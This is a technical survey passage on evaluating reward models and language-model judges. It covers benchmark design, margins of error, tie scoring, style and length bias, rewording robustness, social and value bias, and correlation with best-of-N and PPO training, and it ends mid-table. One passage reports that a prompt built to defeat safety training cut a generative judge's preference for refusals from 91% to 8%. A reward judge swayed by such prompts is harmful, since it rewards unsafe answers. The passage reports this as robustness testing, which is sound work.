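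The right number of answers thus depends on where the labels come from. In mathematics or code, a reference answer or a test program can label a tenth answer as easily as the second, so benchmark builders can use large sets like those in RewardMATH. If people must compare the answers, pairs spread over many prompts are a reasonable choice, particularly for a reward model intended for PPO. Asking annotators only for the best of five answers still takes one comparison per pair, since four comparisons yield four chosen-rejected pairs, all on the same prompt.

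### Which answers and prompts predict best

Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing a reward model on the policy's own answers, although such a test seems closest to how the reward model will be used. They built test sets with answers from one model at a time. Under best-of-N, answers from Llama 3 8B, the policy itself, gave a correlation of 0.64, the lowest of the four models they tried. Vicuna 7B, an older and weaker model, gave 0.70, and RewardBench's original mixture gave 0.75. Under PPO, the policy's own answers did best, at 0.65, but the original mixture reached 0.61, and these differences are about as large as the spread between draws.

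The quality of the answers mattered more than their source. Wen and colleagues ranked many answers to each prompt by gold reward, divided them into groups of neighboring ranks, and drew the chosen and rejected answers from different groups. For best-of-N, the most predictive pairs had a chosen answer from the middle of the ranking and a rejected one from lower down. For PPO, a chosen answer from near the top and a rejected one from the middle worked better. They attribute this to PPO changing the policy more, so that its later answers rank high under the gold reward and the proxy has to distinguish good answers from very good ones. A benchmark for PPO therefore needs rejected answers that are fairly good.

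The prompts should resemble the intended use, at least for best-of-N. Accuracy on RewardBench's mathematics pairs correlated at 0.61 with the NDR on mathematics prompts, while accuracy on the other four categories correlated at only 0.24 to 0.34. For ordinary chat prompts, however, accuracy on the Chat Hard pairs predicted results better than accuracy on the Chat pairs did (0.68 against 0.53), perhaps because most reward models get the easy Chat pairs right.

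Matching categories did not help in the same way under PPO. Mathematics accuracy had a correlation of 0.15 with results on mathematics prompts, and no category had a correlation above 0.31. PPO trains one policy on all the prompts, and Wen and colleagues suspect that the categories influence each other during training. They also had GPT-4o rephrase a growing share of the test prompts without changing their meaning. As that share grew, the correlation between accuracy and PPO results fell steadily, while the correlation with best-of-N results changed little.

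### How much of a score is chance

Even a well-chosen set of prompts is only a sample. If a reward model is right on a share $p$ of $n$ independent prompts, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With the 183 mathematics prompts in RewardBench 2 and a score of 70%, this comes to 6.6 points either way. The table below applies the formula to the published scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which ranked sixth in Malik and colleagues' results.

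| Domain | Prompts | Score | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 495 | 96.4 | ±1.6 |
| Factuality | 475 | 79.9 | ±3.6 |
| Safety | 450 | 94.0 | ±2.2 |
| Mathematics | 183 | 77.0 | ±6.1 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | 50.0 | ±7.7 |
| Ties | 102 | 72.9 | at most ±8.6 |
| Average of the six domains | 1,865 | 78.4 | about ±2.3 |

(The Ties score is not a simple accuracy, but if each prompt's score lies between 0 and 1, the formula gives an upper limit.)

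In the same results, the models in eighth to sixteenth place are all within two points of each other, so their order could easily change with new prompts. Mathematics, precise instruction following and Ties together have 24% of the prompts but contribute about 90% of the variance of the final average, because all six domains count equally. Adding a hundred prompts to Ties would reduce that variance far more than adding them to Focus.

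Setting aside part of a benchmark for tuning makes the problem worse. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used 100 prompts from each of five RewardBench 2 domains to write instructions for language-model judges and tested the judges on the rest. That left 83 prompts for mathematics and 60 for precise instruction following, where the improved Qwen3-8B judge's scores have margins of error of about 10 and 13 points. The paper averaged three runs, which reduces the effect of randomness in the judge's verdicts but not the effect of which prompts happened to be left for testing.

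Differences in software and settings seem to matter less for ordinary reward models. *Poolwise* (2026) reproduced published scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 to within 1.0 point in all twelve comparisons, with a median gap of 0.35. Another kind of score came out 4.8 points too low on RewardBench 2.

### Comparing two reward models on the same prompts

The margins above are too wide for judging whether one reward model is better than another, which is what most benchmark users want to know. Both models face the same prompts, and a hard prompt tends to lower both scores. Only the prompts that exactly one model gets right contribute to the difference between their scores.

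Suppose Model A is right on 128 of the 183 mathematics prompts and Model B on 119, a lead of 4.9 points. If we treat the two scores as separate samples, the margin of error on the difference is 9.6 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. But suppose the item-by-item results show 12 prompts that only A got right and 3 that only B got right. McNemar's test uses only these 15 prompts. If the models were equally good, each prompt would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur only 3.5% of the time. If the split were 45 to 36, A would still lead by nine prompts, but equally good models would often produce a split that uneven.

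The two cases have identical percentages. Benchmark builders should therefore publish the result for every prompt, since otherwise nobody else can make the comparison.

When a benchmark has many answers per prompt, its margin of error should also account for the correlation between comparisons on the same prompt. RewardMATH's 483 problems give 4,347 comparisons between a correct and an incorrect solution, but the nine comparisons for each problem are not independent because they share the same correct solution. For a model that scores at random, the correlation between two such comparisons is exactly 1/3. Its accuracy has a margin of error of 2.8 points, but treating all 4,347 comparisons as independent gives only 1.5.

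Resampling by prompt, a form of the bootstrap, accounts for this. One draws 483 problems at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps all ten solutions to each problem together. One then recalculates the score and repeats the process a few thousand times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. To compare two reward models, one calculates both scores on each redrawn set and records the difference. For an average over domains, like that of RewardBench 2, one resamples within each domain. Pairs that share a prompt should also stay together. RewardBench's four main sections have 2,985 pairs, but Wen and colleagues counted only 2,733 distinct prompts.

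### Scoring judges that compare answers

A conventional reward model scores each answer separately, and every measure described so far can be calculated from those scores. A generative judge can also compare several answers and pick the best, so the tester has to choose a procedure. On RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues tested each judge both ways, asking it to pick the best of the four answers and, separately, to rate each answer alone. They reported the better result, which gives generative judges two attempts where conventional reward models get one.

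The number of answers a judge sees at once can change which judge scores higher. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models with at most 8 billion parameters as judges on four RewardBench 2 domains. When the judges rated answers one at a time, Qwen3-8B scored 32.2% and Mistral 7B scored 7.9%. When they ranked all four answers at once, Qwen3-8B fell to 15.3% and Mistral 7B rose to 30.6%. When they compared answers in pairs, the two scores were close, at 24.8% for Qwen3-8B and 27.3% for Mistral 7B.

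Many of these scores are below the 25% that random picks would get. Tied ratings and verdicts cut off by the judges' 512-token limit are more likely causes than position bias, a preference for answers in a certain place in the list. Wang and colleagues report that position bias severely affects the ranking of all four answers, but a judge that always chose the first of four shuffled answers would still be right about 25% of the time.

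Other 2026 papers used the same Qwen3-8B on the same benchmark with very different results. Yue and colleagues had it choose one answer from all the candidates. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had it compare the chosen answer with each rejected one in both orders, using criteria that the judge writes for each pair. The table lists their percentage scores on the four domains Wang and colleagues used, below the three results from Wang and colleagues.

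| Procedure with Qwen3-8B as judge | Factuality | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Focus | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate each answer alone, 512 tokens | 34.1 | 17.6 | 35.7 | 41.3 | 32.2 |
| Rank all four at once, 512 tokens | 9.8 | 9.2 | 3.6 | 38.5 | 15.3 |
| Compare in pairs, 512 tokens | 24.5 | 13.6 | 12.9 | 48.3 | 24.8 |
| Choose one of all candidates | 52.2 | 30.0 | 59.0 | 74.4 | 53.9 |
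| Duels in both orders with written criteria | 80.3 | 26.9 | 92.9 | 54.2 | 63.6 |

The test prompts differ slightly because Yue and colleagues had set some aside, but that cannot explain why the mathematics score ranges from 3.6 to 92.9%. A reported score, such as Qwen3-8B's on RewardBench 2, means little without the prompt, the token limit and the scoring rule.

Wang and colleagues propose another procedure, in which the judge reads an answer without the prompt and guesses the instruction behind it. Each answer's score is the word overlap between the guess and the real instruction. The method rarely produces ties, and it averaged 34.5% over all 13 models, compared with 21.0% for the best of the other rules. About 60% of that gain comes from the Focus domain, where the average rose from 27.3% to 59.6%. The rejected answers there respond to an altered prompt, so a method that reconstructs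 the prompt is well suited to finding them. In the other three domains, the method scored between 23% and 28%, close to random guessing.

### What a tie is worth

*CE-RM* (2026) calls RewardBench 2 incompatible with judges that compare pairs and leaves out their results. Jia and colleagues show that the benchmark can test such judges, given a rule for ties. They run each comparison twice, swapping the answers' positions, and accept a winner only if both verdicts agree. Contradictory verdicts count as a tie. A prompt counts as a win if the chosen answer beats all three rejected ones, a loss if it loses to any of them, and a tie otherwise.

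If the chosen answer beats two rejected answers in both orders but beats the third only when the chosen answer comes first, Jia and colleagues record the third duel as a tie. A tester who ran that duel in only one order would record a win or a loss, depending on the order. *MatrixReward* (2026), which uses duels to produce training rewards, gives each side half a point for a tie and averages the two orders, so the chosen answer would get 2.5 of 3 points, compared with zero under RewardMATH's strict rule.

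Ties are frequent enough for this to affect the conclusions. On RewardBench 2, Qwen3-8B scored 75.1% as the judge, with ties in 26.9% of the results. The much larger Qwen3-235B scored 90.7%, with ties in 10.6%. In both cases the score and the tie rate add up to more than 100%, which suggests that ties did not count as errors.

If the tie rate refers to prompts, one can estimate the score under the strict rule. Qwen3-235B would have clear wins on 81% of the prompts if Jia and colleagues left ties out of the score, and on 85% if they counted each tie as half. The best conventional reward model in their comparison, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 84.1%, and such models almost never produce ties. Qwen3-235B's apparent lead of more than six points could therefore come mostly from how ties were scored. The same doubt applies to their finding that duels do better than separate ratings (90.7%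 against 86.1%). Some of that advantage may well be real, because *Omni-Reward* (2025) also found that judges do clearly better with pairs, on a benchmark that includes images and other media.

Jia and colleagues argue that ties are useful in training, where the developer can discard comparisons the judge cannot settle. But in best-of-N sampling, the developer still has to return an answer. Publishing the shares of wins, ties and losses separately would let readers count ties in the way that fits their use.

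A benchmark also needs a rule for cases where the judge gives no usable verdict. *RMGAP* (2026), which asks judges for ratings from 1 to 10, assigns a 5 if it cannot extract a rating after three attempts. An unrated answer then ranks above one that the judge rated 4.

The procedures also differ in how many calls to the judge they need. For four answers, picking the best takes one call, rating each answer separately takes four, and comparing the chosen answer with each of the others in both orders takes six. With nine wrong answers, they take 1, 10 and 18 calls. But the pairwise procedure requires knowing which answer is the chosen one, and in actual use nobody knows this. Comparing all ten answers with each other in both orders would take 90 calls. When Yue and colleagues applied their judges to best-of-8 sampling, they used a knockout tournament of pairwise comparisons, which needs fewer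 calls. An answer that beats all the others would win any such tournament, so an answer that wins under the rule of Jia and colleagues would win here too.

Tie rates on a benchmark carry over less well to policy training. When Jia and colleagues trained a policy with Qwen3-235B as the judge, about 30% of the comparisons were ties at the start and 45% by step 70, roughly four times the rate on RewardBench 2. Answers from a single policy resemble each other more than answers from many models do.

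### Pairs, top picks and full rankings on the same answers

Best-of-N accuracy can rank reward models differently from pairwise accuracy and Kendall's τ, even when there are no ties. Suppose the true order of four answers is A, B, C, D. A reward model that ranks them A, D, C, B puts the best answer first but gets only three of the six pairs right, for a τ of 0. Another that ranks them B, A, C, D gets five pairs right, for a τ of 0.67, but best-of-4 sampling would return B instead of A.

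Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, report all three measures on two sets of human rankings, one for image questions and one for video questions. Each prompt has four answers, and best-of-4 accuracy is the main result. Their reward model reads and scores all four answers in one pass. An answer's score can therefore depend on the other answers and their order, so accuracy on separate pairs may differ from accuracy calculated from the scores of a full set.

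They also trained versions that score each answer alone. With Qwen3-VL-4B as the base model, the version that scores answers alone did better on three benchmarks of image pairs (67.4 to 63.6% on VL-RewardBench, for example). The version that reads all answers together did better at picking the best of four, by 58.8 to 49.6% on images and 47.5 to 40.6% on videos. A developer who looked only at the image pairs would have chosen the model that is worse at picking the best of four. The number of answers is probably not the only reason the ranking changed, since the joint version also did better on a benchmark of video pairs. The best-of-four image set has 240 prompts, so each percentage on it has a margin of error of about six points.

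## Testing whether wording, style and bias change the verdict

Adding wrong answers to a benchmark does not reveal whether a reward model relies on a surface cue if all the wrong answers share that cue. Suppose the correct answer is shorter than all nine wrong ones on 90% of prompts and longer than all nine on the rest. A reward model that always ranks shorter answers higher scores 90% whether the correct answer is compared with one wrong answer or all nine, because the nine length comparisons on each prompt give the same result.

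To find out whether a feature such as length changes the verdict, a tester has to change only that feature. The tester takes pairs that the reward model has already scored, rewrites one or both answers in each, and checks that the chosen answer is still the better one. The tester then scores the new versions and counts how many verdicts have reversed. Generative judges can give different verdicts on the same pair, so a tester using them should also rescore some unchanged pairs for comparison.

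Reversals can be far more common than the difference in accuracy suggests. Suppose a model gets 180 of 200 pairs right before the change and 170 after it. Accuracy has fallen by only 5 points, but if 25 pairs went from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right, 20% of the verdicts reversed.

Rewriting both answers in the same way tests whether the verdict stays the same after a change that should not matter. To measure how strongly a feature such as style affects the score, a benchmark can rewrite only one answer so that the feature favors the answer with worse content.

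### Three styles of each answer

*RM-Bench*, released in October 2024, does both. It has 1,327 prompts in chat, code, mathematics and safety. For most of them, GPT-4o wrote a chosen and a rejected answer, both detailed and formatted with Markdown, the markup for headings, lists and bold text. GPT-4o then removed the formatting from each answer to make a plain detailed version, and summarized that to make a concise one. Each prompt therefore has three chosen and three rejected answers, which form nine pairs.

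One prompt is about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer explains that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one says entanglement instead. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave them 4.48 and 4.47, so the error lowered the score by only 0.01. A longer version of the wrong answer got 4.66.

The nine results go into a three-by-three grid. Here is one for an imaginary reward model and the question "What is 17 times 6?", with the score of each answer in brackets:

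| | 112, concise (0.6) | 112, detailed (1.5) | 112, Markdown (1.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **102, concise (1.0)** | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| **102, detailed (1.8)** | Right | Right | Right |
| **102, Markdown (2.1)** | Right | Right | Right |

On the diagonal, both answers have the same style, and the average is the normal accuracy, here 100%. Below the diagonal, the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and the average is the easy accuracy, also 100%. Above the diagonal, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, and the model gets one of three pairs right, for a hard accuracy of 33%. Overall, the model gets 7 of 9 pairs right, or 78%.

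This model adds 0.3 to 0.4 points for a correct answer and 0.8 to 0.9 for a long one. It therefore distinguishes 102 from 112 in any style, but still ranks a detailed wrong answer above a concise right one.

Real reward models behave in much the same way. FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM scored 93.3% on the easy chat pairs, 72.1% on the normal ones and 18.6% on the hard ones. If the score gaps are normally distributed with the same spread throughout, a more elaborate style moved the comparison about 1.5 to 2.5 times as far as being correct did. (*RM-Bench* gives the number of chat prompts as 129 in one place and 183 in another. The published chat scores fit 183, while the total of 1,327, which *AdaJudge* (2026) also uses in rounded form, fits 129. Chat scores from different papers may therefore rest on different prompts.)

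### What a rule based on length would score

A rule that always picks the more elaborate style gets every easy pair right and every hard pair wrong, and has to guess on normal pairs. Its overall average is therefore 50%, no better than random scoring.

A rule that always picks the longer answer would produce nearly this result. In chat, the chosen answers with Markdown average 423 tokens and the rejected ones in plain detailed text average 406, so the longer-answer rule would miss some of the easy pairs. The table compares the style rule and its opposite with several reward models. The three Gemma rows come from *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), and the other models' scores come from *RM-Bench*.

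| Rule or reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the more elaborate style | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Always the plainer style | 0 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 88.6 | 67.1 | 34.9 | 63.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (DPO) | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
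| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted, 3 targets | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted, 15 targets | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 |

A robust model should have high and about equal accuracy on easy, normal and hard pairs, and none of the models in the table comes near that. High hard accuracy alone doesn't show robustness, because a model biased toward plain answers will have it too. SOLAR has the highest hard accuracy in the table, but it does worse on easy pairs than on hard ones, so it has this bias.

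Hard accuracy has to be read alongside normal accuracy because similar hard scores can have different causes. Skywork's model scored 33.9% on hard chat pairs and 30.7% on hard code pairs, but on normal pairs it scored 80.0% in chat and only 56.9% in code. In chat, it usually picked the better answer unless style favored the worse one, while in code its accuracy was close to chance even on normal pairs.

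The label audit found that some of the hard chat pairs are also faulty, because shortening an answer can change its quality as well as its style.

Style bias starts in the training data. Wang, Donoway and Murfet cite a finding that the longer answer is chosen in 56 to 63% of pairs in open preference datasets, and that reward models turn this mild imbalance into a strong link between length and reward. They tried to undo this bias without collecting new data. They estimated how giving each training pair more weight would affect the model's errors on *RM-Bench*, then retrained Gemma 2 9B after reweighting the training pairs to make it do worse on the benchmark's easy pairs and better on its hard ones.

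With three targets, one for each difficulty level, hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points and easy accuracy fell by 14.0. One would expect this if the model had come to rely less on style without getting better at recognizing correct answers. The version with fifteen targets, which treats each subject separately, raised the overall average by 1.7 points but lowered the score on RewardBench 2 by 4.3. RewardBench 2 is the more independent check because the targets came from *RM-Bench*, and neither version improved on it.

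Generative judges now have higher average scores. In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge that first lists the differences between two answers and marks each as material or immaterial. Length and formatting count as immaterial unless the prompt asks for them. The version based on Qwen3-8B scored 76.1% on *RM-Bench*, compared with 72.5% for GPT-4o and 67.7% for ArmoRM, the leader in the original RewardBench paper. Chen and colleagues call this the state of the art, but their comparison omits a series of reward models trained on 26 million curated pairs. Wang, Donoway and Murfet describe those models as the most robust so far to length and formatting.

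Their main comparison also breaks the scores down by subject, not by difficulty. With an average of 76.1%, hard accuracy could be as low as 28%, so the average does not show that the judge ignores style.

### Twenty-eight ways to change a prompt or an answer

*RM-Bench* covers only length and Markdown. Wu and colleagues presented a broader test, reWordBench, at the language-processing conference EMNLP in 2025. They applied 28 changes to pairs from the original RewardBench. Some are fixed templates, such as putting quotation marks around the text. Others imitate noise that might occur in practice, including typos, paraphrases and speech-recognition errors. The rest each target one subject, such as code. Most of the changes affect both answers alike, so the better answer should stay better.

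Wu and colleagues tested ten of the top models on RewardBench, seven that output scores and three generative ones. The table shows the pairwise accuracy, in percent, of two scoring models and one generative model before and after each change. The accuracy before the change varies because each change applies to different pairs.

| Change | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | InternLM2-20B-reward | Skywork-Critic-70B (generative) |
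|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks added | 91 → 92 | 92 → 91 | 95 → 95 |
| Typos from neighboring keys | 91 → 87 | 88 → 82 | 92 → 90 |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 91 → 75 | 88 → 80 | 92 → 82 |
| Letters replaced by look-alikes | 90 → 59 | 88 → 53 | 92 → 59 |
| Answer formats swapped (mathematics) | 95 → 73 | 94 → 95 | 97 → 83 |
| Variables renamed, spaces removed (code) | 93 → 91 | 96 → 94 | 99 → 96 |
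| Misleading comments (code) | 93 → 22 | 96 → 56 | 99 → 42 |

Small typographical changes lower these models' scores only slightly, while paraphrases lower them by 8 to 16 points. Part of that drop may come from paraphrases that changed the meaning, since Llama 3 70B wrote them and Wu and colleagues checked only a small number by hand.

In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, a box around the final answer identifies the human-written solution, and swapping the answer formats tests whether models rely on this cue. Skywork's 8B model lost 23 points when the box moved to the wrong solution, while InternLM2 lost none. The cue therefore inflated only some models' scores, which affects their ranking as well. Across the whole benchmark, 18 of the 28 changes displaced the score-based model that had been most accurate before the change.

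The largest drops come from the least natural changes. The misleading comments call the working code bad and the buggy code good, so they add false information about quality as well as changing the wording. Safety results varied even more under prompts designed to defeat safety training. With one such prompt, the share of pairs in which a 70B generative judge favored the refusal fell from 91% to 8%, while the share for Skywork's 8B model stayed at about 90%.

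In a few cases accuracy went up. When Wu and colleagues appended meaningless phrases to the text, QRM-Llama3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. They measure robustness by the drop in accuracy, so this model looks better than perfectly robust, even though the added phrases reversed at least 12% of its verdicts.

### Training a reward model to ignore rewording

Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. Here $s$ is the human rating of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, $\tilde{y}$ is a paraphrase of the answer, and $r$ is the model's score. The loss for one answer is

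$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2$$

The first term penalizes inaccurate scores and the second penalizes inconsistent ones, with $\alpha$ set to 10. If the human rating is 3.5 and the model scores the answer 3.0 but its paraphrase 2.4, the first term is 0.25 and the second is 3.6.

The table compares this model with one trained on the same data in the standard way. "Reworded" is the average over all the changes in reWordBench.

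| RewardBench section | Original pairs, standard → consistent | Reworded pairs, standard → consistent | Drop, standard → consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 90.5 | 78.3 → 82.6 | 15.3 → 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 66.4 | 54.1 → 57.7 | 16.6 → 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 78.9 | 75.3 → 73.1 | 9.2 → 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 84.9 | 65.9 → 69.1 | 20.7 → 15.8 |

The drop in accuracy after rewording is smaller for the consistent model in every section, but a smaller drop can also come from lower accuracy on the original pairs. That accounts for about half of the 7.9-point reduction in Chat Hard. In Safety, the consistent model is less accurate on both the original and the reworded pairs. A model that gave every answer nearly the same score regardless of quality could show no drop at all, so robustness tests should always report accuracy after the change as well.

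The gain on reworded pairs in the other three sections is more convincing, particularly because training used only paraphrases, yet the model improved on other kinds of change. Oddly, it improved little or not at all on paraphrases in Chat Hard and Reasoning. Other researchers have since used the benchmark to compare remedies. For example, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses it to test its own training method with reward models built on Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5.

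### Social bias

The same procedure can test for social bias by changing a word such as "he" to "she". Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 models, 24 of which had published RewardBench scores. In one test, each pair contained two sentences about a person in some occupation, identical except that one used a male pronoun and the other a female pronoun. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 scored the male version higher in 73% of the pairs, while Eurus-RM-7B scored the female version higher in 65%.

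In a second test, the model chooses between a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation of a text. The Skywork model picked the anti-stereotypical one in 60% of pairs about religion, 57% about race, 42% about professions and 36% about gender. Its overall rate of 49% looks neutral only because these opposite biases cancel out.

Models with higher RewardBench scores tended to show less bias in some of these categories. Across the 24 models, the scores had a correlation of 0.56 with avoiding racial stereotypes and 0.52 with avoiding religious ones. The correlation with avoiding gender stereotypes was −0.37, too weak to rule out chance, and the correlation with the size of the pronoun bias was −0.09. Of the 16 models in the study trained specifically as reward models, 12 significantly favored gender stereotypes and none favored the reverse.

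The tests have weaknesses too. Among the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied closely, ArmoRM had almost no pronoun bias but the strongest preference for gender stereotypes, so a model can pass one test of gender bias and fail another. The verdicts also depend on the prompt, since adding an explicit instruction to complete the sentence cut the Skywork model's preference for male pronouns from 73% to 61%. A model can also go too far in avoiding stereotypes. InternLM2-7B-reward preferred an irrelevant sentence to a stereotypical but fitting one in 56% of pairs.

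### Values from the base model

The link between benchmark scores and racial or religious stereotypes came mostly from differences between model families. It disappeared within a family, such as the reward models built on Llama 3. This suggests that some of a reward model's preferences come from the language model it is built on.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models built on either Llama or Gemma. They asked value-laden questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and compared the scores the models gave to many one-word answers. Earlier work had found that a Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and a Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

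On 27 variations that asked about something good, the Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships lower. The Gemma models' 10 top-scoring words included an average of 5 about relationships and none about achievement, compared with 3.7 and 2.3 for the Llama models. On another 27 variations that asked about something bad, such as "the worst thing ever", the pattern reversed. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the probabilities that the underlying language models assign to these words, even before any instruction training. The difference persisted when they trained their own reward models with identical data and settings.

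A benchmark with chosen and rejected answers can't detect this, because neither "Love" nor "Freedom" is wrong. Two reward models could have the same accuracy and still reward different values when a question has more than one acceptable answer. A policy trained on such scores may not adopt those values, since the top-scoring words only indicate which way training would push it.

### Do these failures carry over to training?

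Wu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that robustness tests help predict how well a reward model works in use. They used both the standard and the consistent reward model to pick the best of 64 answers and to select answers for fine-tuning a policy. Llama 3 70B judged the consistent model's results better in up to 59% of comparisons. The standard model had scored higher on the original pairs in all four sections of RewardBench, so in this case robustness was a better guide to the results than accuracy on those pairs.

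The advantage is modest, and language-model judges tend to favor longer answers. Wu and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on answers that differed in length by at most three tokens. The consistent model still won 58% and 57% of the comparisons for best-of-64, but only 52% after fine-tuning. These samples had 100 to 250 comparisons, so the margin of error is 6 to 10 points, and the fine-tuning result could easily be due to chance.

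The evidence from *RM-Bench* supports the same conclusion but is weaker. *RM-Bench* compared four reward models, each trained on a different preference dataset, with the policies that PPO produced from them. Reward models with higher hard accuracy in chat led to policies whose results depended less on length and formatting. However, three of the four models scored between 13 and 20% on hard chat accuracy and the fourth scored 53%, so the trend depends heavily on one model.

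*RM-Bench* scores also correlated at 0.55 with the policies' results in mathematics, code and safety, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. The published p-values (0.07 and 0.51) are consistent with a sample of twelve points, presumably four models in three subjects. With so few points, the difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance. *RM-Bench* warns that the correlation may not hold for other base models or training methods.

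Other results show that a reward model can fail an artificial test and still be useful. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B got only 28% of the hard mathematics pairs right, far below chance, and *RM-Bench* suggests that such models may give a policy misleading rewards. In the best-of-64 tests on MATH500 described earlier, however, the policy solved 39.4% of problems with this model, compared with 29.6% with Beaver, whose scores looked close to random. The likely reason is that 64 answers from one policy to the same problem are similar in style, so the reward model rarely has to choose between a terse correct solution and an elaborate wrong one. That would make its normal accuracy in mathematics, 66%, more relevant here than its accuracy on the hard pairs.

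PPO differs from best-of-N because the policy can change its style during training. If the reward model rewards length, each update can make the answers a little longer, and the policy then learns partly from comparisons between plain and elaborate answers. Hard accuracy should therefore matter more for PPO than for best-of-N. Look-alike letters, which cut accuracy to between 53 and 59% in the table above, matter much less for either method, because a policy that almost never writes them will rarely be rewarded for them.

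## Checking the benchmark against best-of-N and reinforcement learning results

*RM-Bench* compared its scores with PPO results for only four reward models, too few to show whether a high score leads to a better policy. A more informative check applies many reward models in the same way and correlates the results with their benchmark scores.

### How to run the check

The reward models should cover the range of benchmark scores that users will choose from and come from different developers, base models and training data. Ten versions of one model would mostly show how its settings affect it. The tester then uses the same policy, prompts and optimization for each reward model, with N fixed for best-of-N sampling and an equal tuning budget for PPO. The results are measured on tasks that share no prompts with the benchmark, since shared prompts can inflate the correlation with benchmark scores.

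The last step is the correlation $r$ between benchmark scores and results, with an interval. The usual method, Fisher's transformation, converts $r$ to a value $z$ whose error is roughly normal:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad z \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of reward models. Converting the two ends back gives the 95% interval for $r$. With a correlation of 0.5 from nine models, $z$ is 0.55 and the margin is 0.80, so the interval runs from −0.25 to 0.87. The number of models matters a great deal:

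| Correlation | 9 models | 17 models | 113 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.25 to 0.87 | 0.03 to 0.79 | 0.35 to 0.63 |
| 0.87 | 0.49 to 0.97 | 0.67 to 0.95 | 0.82 to 0.91 |

A tester needs at least 16 reward models for the 95% confidence interval around an observed correlation of 0.5 to exclude zero. The formula for this interval assumes that the models are independent draws, but many share a base model or a dataset. If 113 reward models therefore carried only as much information as 20 independent ones, the interval for a correlation of 0.87 would widen to between 0.70 and 0.95.

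### Best-of-16 with 113 reward models

Malik and colleagues ran the largest of these checks for RewardBench 2. They drew 16 answers to each prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. The prompts came from seven public tests covering school and competition mathematics, code, instruction following, factual questions, mixed reasoning tasks and general chat. For each of 113 reward models, they graded the answer it scored highest for each prompt. The average result correlated at 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score.

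Factuality best predicted the average, perhaps because false statements hurt an answer in most kinds of task. The mathematics domain strongly predicted results in mathematics and code. Focus and Ties were less predictive, which Malik and colleagues attribute to none of the seven tests requiring those skills.

The choice of policy contributed to the 0.87 correlation. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger policies, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, but found them too good for this check. More of these policies' 16 answers were right, so the reward model's choice mattered less, and results on the seven tests stopped correlating with one another. A developer with a strong policy and easy prompts should therefore expect the benchmark to predict best-of-N results less well than 0.87 suggests.

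### PPO with 17 reward models

For the PPO check, Malik and colleagues started from the same model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, and trained it with each of 17 reward models. They graded the trained policies on nine tests. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on these tests, and Tulu 3 8B DPO, a version of it trained directly on the same preference data, averaged 60.3.

Nine of the reward models came from the same model lineage as the policy and were trained on prompts similar to those used in PPO. Their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score of the nine, 55.5. Three more reward models, trained on deliberately flipped labels, scored 41.4, 22.1 and 6.1 on the benchmark, and their policies scored 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0. The benchmark score thus separated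 bad reward models from adequate ones but was little help in choosing among the adequate ones.

The other five had some of the highest benchmark scores, from 65.8 to 72.6, but did worse in PPO than all nine matched models. Among these five, a higher benchmark score always went with a lower policy result. Three of them started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a Tulu model. The other two started from Tulu but were trained only on Skywork's preference data, whose prompts differ from those in the PPO runs.

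Several of the 17 reward models share a learning rate and training length, so they can be compared fairly cleanly. A cell with two figures covers two such models.

| Reward model built on | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
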